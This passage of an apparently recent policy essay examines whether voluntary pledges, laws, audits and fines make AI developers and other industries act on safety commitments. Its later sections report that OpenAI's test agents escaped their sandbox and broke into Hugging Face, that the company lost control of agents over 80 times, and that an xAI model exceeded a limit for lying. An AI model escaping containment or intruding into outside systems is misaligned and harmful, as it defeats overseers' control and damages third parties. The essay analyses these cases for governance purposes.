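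The studies above measure whole companies, but AI principles are also supposed to influence the people who write the software. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. A random half read that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

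Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas, such as how much user data to collect. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

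This experiment has the cleanest design of the studies here because random assignment solves the selection problem. But it tested the effect of a few minutes' exposure to a document rather than years in a company that enforces one. The sample was too small to detect modest effects, and the comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered. Similar experiments in other fields have had mixed results, and several found that a code reduced unethical choices.

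More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software. They may have differed from their classmates in other ways, since they weren't assigned to follow the news. But a company that wants its engineers to take a safety framework seriously could reasonably spend less time on the principles and more on what happened at Hugging Face.

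### When promises went with real change

Pressure from a regulator is the most common feature of the more successful programmes. Griffiths and colleagues report, in a review of earlier research, that plants inspectors had visited beforehand were more likely to join 33/50 and to cut pollution under it. In a programme for metal finishers, the threat of regulation helped explain the reductions by both participants and non-participants.

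In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's biggest polluters to set their own goals for reducing pollution. Forty-four joined, along with nine other plants. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited plants cut their air pollution significantly whether or not they joined. The invitation itself may have mattered, because managers learned from it that the regulator knew who they were. Joining seems to have had some additional effect on pollutants that the Clean Air Act already regulated.

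The best-known success of self-regulation is in the American nuclear industry, where the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that an industry institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that, compared with Responsible Care, the institute dealt with fewer companies, which regulation partly shielded from competition, and could turn to a powerful regulator. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

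*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business lists similar features, including clear, impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. The certification result suggests that evaluation without pressure may achieve little.

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, but the AI companies compete fiercely. When President Trump signed the White House accord, he also promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development, which removed much of the threat of regulation that might have made the accord effective. Some threat still comes from the EU and several American states.

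### How a pledge can work without a fine

A company may keep its promises to protect its reputation, but this requires someone to notice a breach and customers to care. The emissions study suggests that neither is common. Kraft Heinz and FedEx were partial exceptions. After headlines reported that they had missed their targets, their shares fell over the following days to about 6% and 4% below what investors would normally have expected. Two cases prove little, but AI safety gets more press attention than most emissions targets, and watchdog groups now compare companies' conduct with their frameworks. After one xAI model far exceeded the company's limit for lying, a later one scored just inside it, though this may have been luck rather than an effort to meet the limit.

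Employees can also hold a company to its word, since a written rule gives them a respectable reason to refuse an order. Google's staff obtained such a rule by protesting in 2018, though the company removed it in 2025. But a promise can also pressure staff in the wrong direction, as Holden Karnofsky said of Anthropic's promise to pause.

Customers and investors have more money at stake. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks could all reward safer developers. They give the example of owners of commercial buildings who replaced their roofs to get lower insurance premiums. An insurer could similarly charge less to an AI developer that kept to its safety framework. The proposal is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the market already works this way. In the best-known case, the opposite happened,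 and Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it kept its limits on military use.

The law can make a voluntary promise riskier to break. Consumer protection laws generally ban companies from deceiving their customers, and SB 53 also bans misleading statements about frameworks. But a court may not treat a statement of AI principles such as "We value safety" as a factual claim, because it is almost impossible to disprove.

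A pledge can spread a practice by making it normal, and the best evidence that AI pledges have an effect is of this kind. Only a few developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies pledged there to publish one, and four more joined later. Of these 20, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing by late 2025 and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something different. That leaves twelve, which is also the number of frameworks METR compared, so every company with a framework appears to have signed the pledge.

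Several of these companies published close to the February 2025 deadline, before California passed SB 53 and before the EU's duties for these models applied. The pledge therefore probably caused some of them to publish, or at least to publish sooner. The EU AI Act may also have contributed, since companies knew its duties were coming. Publishing a document is also much easier than delaying a product. OpenAI's pause on Astra was a harder step, but by then the company had legal duties in both California and the EU, so the pause isn't clear evidence that voluntary promises work.

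Finally, a voluntary pledge can provide the basis for a law. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require safety frameworks like those companies had already created voluntarily. This influence on regulation may turn out to be the most important effect of the early frameworks, and it doesn't depend on whether the companies followed them. However, Griffiths and colleagues note that companies may also join voluntary programmes to delay regulation. Legislators who hear that the industry has already solved a problem may turn to another one.

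### When does breaking a promise pay?

A simple model helps to show which of these pressures could matter. Breaking a promise pays if

gain from launching > chance of detection × (loss of reputation + fine)

Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain safeguards before it releases a model, and the work will take another month. All figures here are invented. Launching now would bring in an extra $300 million. There is a 20% chance that the public would find out, in which case the damage to the company's reputation would cost it $600 million. The promise is voluntary, so there is no fine. The expected cost of breaking it is 0.2 × $600 million, or $120 million, which is less than the extra $300 million, so the company can expect to gain by launching now.

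Suppose a company would gain $300 million by breaking a voluntary commitment to wait, but would lose $600 million if it were caught. If the chance of detection were 20%, the expected cost of breaking the commitment would be $120 million, so the company would not wait. It would wait if the chance were above 50%. An auditor who raised the chance to 70% would bring the expected cost to $420 million. Without an auditor, a fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, would add only $200,000 to the expected cost. A fine of $1.2 billion, the EU's maximum for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, would raise the expected cost to $360 million, which is enough to make the company wait.

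Now add a rival that has made no promise and has a similar model ready. If the first company waits, the rival will win customers worth $500 million, so the gain from launching now rises to $800 million:

| Conditions | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Does breaking it pay with no rival ($300 million gain)? | Does it pay with a rival ($800 million gain)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor, no fine | $120 million | Yes | Yes |
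| Auditor, no fine | $420 million | No | Yes |
| No auditor, $1.2 billion fine | $360 million | No | Yes |
| Auditor and $1.2 billion fine | $1.26 billion | No | No |

With a rival and no fine, the company would break its promise even if it were certain to be caught, because $800 million is more than $600 million.

The 20% chance of detection may be too high. If the press noticed broken AI promises as rarely as it noticed missed emissions targets (3 out of 88), the expected cost would be about $20 million. But the model leaves out the company's own losses from an accident. If launching early raised the chance of a disaster costing the company $10 billion by two percentage points, the expected cost would rise by $200 million. The company without a rival would then wait, even with no auditor or fine. Managers who believe their own warnings about AI therefore need less outside pressure to wait.

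The company's third option is to rewrite the promise before it applies. It might lose some goodwill, but nobody could accuse it of a breach. Among the companies with emissions targets, more than three times as many stopped reporting as recorded a failure. Anthropic was more open when it dropped its promise to pause, but the new policy still freed it from the old obligation.

### Must a promise made alone fail?

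Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard inconvenient safety policies. In the model, this prediction holds for a company that faces a rival and has only its reputation to lose. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 fits the prediction well.

Whether a company keeps a voluntary promise depends on how much it would lose by doing so, so some promises can survive competition. Publishing test results puts a company at little disadvantage, and it may keep a promise to do so whatever its rivals do. A short delay may lose few customers, especially if the rival is months behind. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay if no competitor is close applies when waiting would hurt the company least, so it will probably keep the promise if that situation ever arises. The promise offers little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

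One reply to Hermle and Leicht is that companies could promise together, or make each promise conditional on the others. If two rivals both agree to wait a month, each is still tempted to launch first, because it could take $500 million of business from the one that is waiting. But if each may launch as soon as the other does, and can do so within three days, the first to launch would have the market to itself for only a tenth of the month. It would win about $50 million of the other's business, which would reduce its total gain to $350 million. The expected cost of launching early would be $420 million with an auditor, so both companies would wait, but only $120 million without one, so both would launch.

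A joint promise can therefore succeed where a lone one fails, but only if someone checks that companies keep it. Responsible Care and the banking alliance were joint promises, and neither produced the improvements its members advertised. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three reasons why such schemes are fragile: poor performers join to improve their image, members do less than they promised once they have joined, and companies that stay out still benefit if the industry's reputation improves. If the promises are conditional, one careless company can also release all the others from theirs.

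Competition law is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far members of an industry can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement. American banks threatened to leave the net-zero alliance in 2022 over legal risks, according to a *Financial Times* report that Sastry and colleagues cite. An agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their products could look like a cartel, even if they had a good reason for it. A government could exempt such an agreement and check compliance itself, but that would be close to regulation.

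## Do legally required risk assessments change what companies do?

A law can require an assessment from companies that would never volunteer one, but it can't easily make them act on the results. The laws on frontier AI are too new to show how often companies do, so older requirements give a better idea. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, the EU has required privacy assessments since 2018, and American federal agencies have had to assess environmental impacts since 1970.

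### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. The hospital's CV ranker selected 24% of women and 30% of men, so its ratio for women would be 0.8. American regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the tool would just avoid suspicion. Yet it missed 40% of the qualified women and only 20% of the qualified men. The audit wouldn't reveal this because the ratio doesn't account for who is qualified.

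*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, doesn't use hiring software, or concluded that its recruiters rely on the software too little for the law to apply.

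Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's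 staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators sent only three to the right place.

Complaint-based enforcement works poorly for hiring software because applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better reviews would catch faulty audits, but officials would also need to be able to inspect how employers hire to find those that had published nothing.

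### Privacy assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must consult the regulator if it can't reduce a high risk, but it normally keeps the assessment private. Researchers therefore can't count how many organisations skipped the assessment or compare the others' assessments with what they did. Most of the useful evidence comes from individual cases.

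One case concerns My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023. Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and its privacy regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's risks, particularly to teenagers. Snap revised its assessment, and in 2024 the regulator accepted it and closed the case. The chatbot remained available throughout. The regulator clearly got Snap to improve its assessment, but it is harder to tell whether this made teenagers any safer.

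A Dutch assessment of Microsoft Office had a more definite effect. The Dutch justice ministry published it in 2018, and it identified eight high risks, mostly from data the software sent to Microsoft about how people used it. After the ministry negotiated for about 300,000 government computers, Microsoft changed its software and contract terms. A follow-up in 2019 found that it had dealt with those risks in the main desktop version. The ministry was a customer that had commissioned and published the assessment itself, and it could credibly threaten to buy other software.

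The position of the people doing the assessment matters too. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) compares two American departments that adopted radio-readable identity documents under the same legal duty to assess privacy. The State Department's assessment was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security examined its plans seriously. Homeland Security had a privacy office with expert staff, a leader of high standing and support from outside the department. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit AI ethics staff's accounts of lacking authority.

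### Risk reports from large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to carry out yearly assessments of systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish a version of both documents. Platforms published the first batch in late 2024. A coalition of campaign groups complained that the platforms wrote mostly about what users post, said little about risks from their own design, and gave little data to show that their safeguards worked.

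Publication let outsiders make that criticism, but no one could test the platforms' claims until the European Commission investigated. In July 2025 it provisionally concluded that the shopping site Temu had written an inaccurate assessment, which relied on general industry information instead of information about its own marketplace. Officials had arranged test purchases and found that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe or otherwise illegal goods, including baby toys.

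TikTok Lite is the best example of a product changing because a company hadn't done a required risk assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't assessed the scheme's risks, including addiction, before launch, and it threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok withdrew the scheme within days and, that August, made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU. The omission was easy to prove, the feature was new, and TikTok could drop it with little harm to its business. The Commission may not have these advantages with a frontier model.

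Other DSA cases have been slower. The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began. It fined X €120 million for failings that included misleading verification badges and poor access to data for researchers, not for a bad risk assessment. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that platforms nonetheless took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and open cases. This is plausible, though he gives no measurements.

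### Fifty years of environmental assessments

Before an American federal agency builds a dam or approves a mine, the law requires it to assess the environmental effects and publish its findings, but not to choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the Supreme Court explained that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". SB 53 similarly makes developers describe how they handle risks without setting a limit on those risks.

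Forecasts in environmental assessments have often been poor. Buckley (1991) compared numerical predictions in Australian assessments with what later happened and found they were 44% accurate on average. They were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected. Many other predictions were too vague to check, and few people had gone back to check the rest. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a developer's estimate of how many attacks its filters would stop with the number they actually stopped.

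Agencies did change some projects, however. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of two agencies, Serge Taylor credits the combination of environmental specialists inside the agencies and opponents outside who could challenge a bad assessment in court. A judge could halt a project until the agency corrected its assessment, so engineers who wanted to start building took the specialists' warnings seriously. In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), Bradley Karkkainen writes that agencies also often reduced a project's harm to avoid a full assessment, but he criticises the system for seldom checking whether those measures worked.

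Lawsuits had drawbacks. Agencies had reason to write for the judge who might read the assessment rather than the manager deciding where to put the dam. A government review in 2020 found that full assessments had taken four and a half years on average, and the final documents averaged more than 600 pages. A frontier model might be obsolete before anyone finished such an assessment. AI law could adopt the power to stop a project over a missing or dishonest assessment without letting every disagreement about its contents go to court.

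### What AI developers changed

The new AI laws have had their clearest effect on what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents that cover more kinds of risk than their voluntary frameworks. California's AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic did so, but xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj expects similar arguments against other transparency laws. A federal court refused to suspend AB 2013, and xAI's appeal was still pending in July, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). If xAI wins, SB 53's publication requirements could be vulnerable too.

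There is less evidence that the laws changed how companies build or release models. SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that critics thought the company's framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation that the release broke the law, and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". No penalty appears to have followed. OpenAI's decision not to correct the framework's disputed clause before the release suggests that it had little fear of the law.

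OpenAI made much larger changes after the break-in at Hugging Face, and said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was responding to a public failure, and might have made the changes without any AI law. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

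The company's position on regulation changed as well. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California's governor to avoid rules that duplicated those of similar governments, and noted that it intended to sign the EU's Code. A year later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that this could create a "moat" around large developers because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. The risk is real, but most start-ups would be exempt if the monitoring duty had the same revenue threshold as SB 53's heavier duties.

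### The cases over Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, state attorneys general acted without waiting for a stronger AI law. In early August, 15 of them sent the company a letter telling it to preserve its records and suggesting that it might have broken state and federal laws (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

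On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. He enforces SB 53, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The second concerns public nuisances, which are activities that unreasonably interfere with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

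The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but removed the models' safeguards, missed signs of an escape and failed to follow its own policies. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 was meant to punish conduct like breaching published safety policies. The state may still use SB 53 in the case, because California's courts let it treat a violation of another law as unfair competition. But the older laws cover more conduct, since they have no computing threshold, minimum number of deaths or exception for tests.

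OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The reply may explain why other developers should worry, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on the allegations. The nuisance claim is probably the less certain of the two, because Californian local governments won such a case against makers of lead paint but lost one against opioid manufacturers at trial in 2021.

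Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up gains from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). An order that controlled how OpenAI tests its models could change the company's conduct more than SB 53 has so far.

Members of the public can't enforce SB 53, except over retaliation against whistleblowers (Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of September 21, 2025* (2025)). A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, therefore sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking law over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The suit relies on a provision, in force since January, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents'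 Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The group must also show that it was itself injured, and says its staff lost dozens of hours briefing people on the breach. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hugging Face could prove injury much more easily, but it hadn't sued.

### How large are the fines?

Three per cent of Alphabet's yearly turnover would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph, so Google's parent company takes in over €300 billion a year. At that rate, it would earn enough to pay each of these fines in the following time:

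| Law | Maximum fine | Time Alphabet needs to take in the money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | 11 days |
| New York State and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Under 5 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | About a minute and a half |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | 2 seconds |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | A quarter of a second |
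| New York City's hiring law | $1,500 per violation | Less than a fifth of a second |

Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the minimum for SB 53's main duties to apply, would take in $1 million in about 18 hours.

Even the smallest fines can add up, because a court may count many violations. If it counted each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control once, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law would be $200,000. If it counted every misleading message to a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

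Even the EU's maximum fine may matter less than it appears to. Judging by the X case, the Commission may take years to impose a fine and then set it far below the maximum. An order to withdraw a model or stop a test could cost a company more than the fine, and sooner.

### Can regulators check what companies tell them?

Authorities in the US and the EU have struggled to get information from AI companies. Bonta's complaint describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. The EU's AI Office also found that the documents it first received from OpenAI and Anthropic were insufficient. Bonta can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, while the AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

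Using such powers requires staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has since given the office more duties, such as supervising many products that companies build on their own models. The office could raise money by charging developers a fee, as the Commission does with large platforms under the DSA, but the AI Act does not provide for one.

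New York's experience suggests that these worries are justified. Checking an impact ratio requires little more than division and a list of what the law requires in an audit, yet city officials missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found. To check a frontier developer's claim that its model can't take over a hospital network, officials would need people who could try to make it do so, and those people can usually earn far more at the developer.

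A small office can still achieve something by choosing its cases well. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can make a company's promises binding if they resolve a concern about systemic risk. The Commission used a similar power to end TikTok's reward scheme in less than four months. A developer might, for example, promise to keep its test models off the internet until an evaluator had checked the barriers. The Commission would then only have to check whether the developer kept that promise, without first having to establish what "appropriate" security means.

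### Who should choose the auditors?

Governments are increasingly turning to private auditors for this work, as the White House accord and Illinois's law show. But there may not be enough people who understand frontier models and don't already depend on developers for income.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

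Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of a model. But the experiment is unusually strong evidence that the same legal duty can produce false reports or real improvements, depending on who hires and checks the auditor. This evidence favours the state-assigned evaluators in California's AB 1 over Illinois's system.

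An independent auditor also needs access to more than the finished model, because an auditor who can only send it questions may miss abilities that its safeguards hide. With access to the company's records, staff and least-restricted version of the model, an auditor can check whether the company's tests were fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide much of this, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same tool and reach conclusions that cannot be compared.

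### Who should write the auditors' standards?

Developers know the technology best, but if they write the standards, an audit may confirm only that they met a low standard they set themselves. Government officials are more independent, but they know less about the models and change their rules slowly. To combine the strengths of both approaches, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets," in which licensed private regulators compete to achieve results set by the government.

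Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would take away the licence of any regulator whose clients didn't achieve the required results.

For example, a government might set a limit on how often a developer's agents may enter outsiders' systems without permission. One regulator might require its clients to test models on computers with no physical connection to the internet. Another might allow a connection but watch every action and stop the test when an agent tried something suspicious. If the second method proved cheaper and equally safe, more developers would choose it, and the legislature wouldn't have to rewrite the law.

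The proposal could attract experts whom a government can't afford, and it gives them a reason to keep improving their methods. But a regulator that needs customers may be tempted to go easy on them. With only half a dozen frontier developers to serve, it could lose much of its income by refusing to approve one model. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger precaution, in which regulators still compete on their methods but the government assigns them to companies. Companies could then no longer choose their regulator, which would reduce the pressure on regulators to keep costs down.

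Regulators are also hard to judge by results when the worst results are rare. Suppose the government will tolerate one catastrophe every 100 years, and a careless regulator lets the risk rise to one every 20. That regulator would still have about a 77% chance (0.95^5) of seeing no catastrophe in its first five years, and in that case its record would look as good as a careful rival's. The government would do better to count smaller failures. OpenAI's 80 losses of control are frequent enough for comparisons between companies, provided a developer can't improve its score by failing to notice or report them.

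Some people object that any standard written now would become hard to change before anyone knows what works. Once employers and auditors have built their systems around a required measure, they have little reason to calculate a better one. New York City's law partly supports this objection. The measure it requires covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it ignores qualifications. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for the audits the law requires, list the choice of demographic groups, the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the problems that other legislators should address.

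However, the same law should have required every large employer to declare whether it uses such software. Legislators didn't need to know the best test for bias to do that. They could likewise require frontier developers to record every escape, give auditors access to those records and let someone other than the developer choose the auditor, while leaving the choice of tests open. Without such rules, nobody could tell whether a new test was better than the old one.
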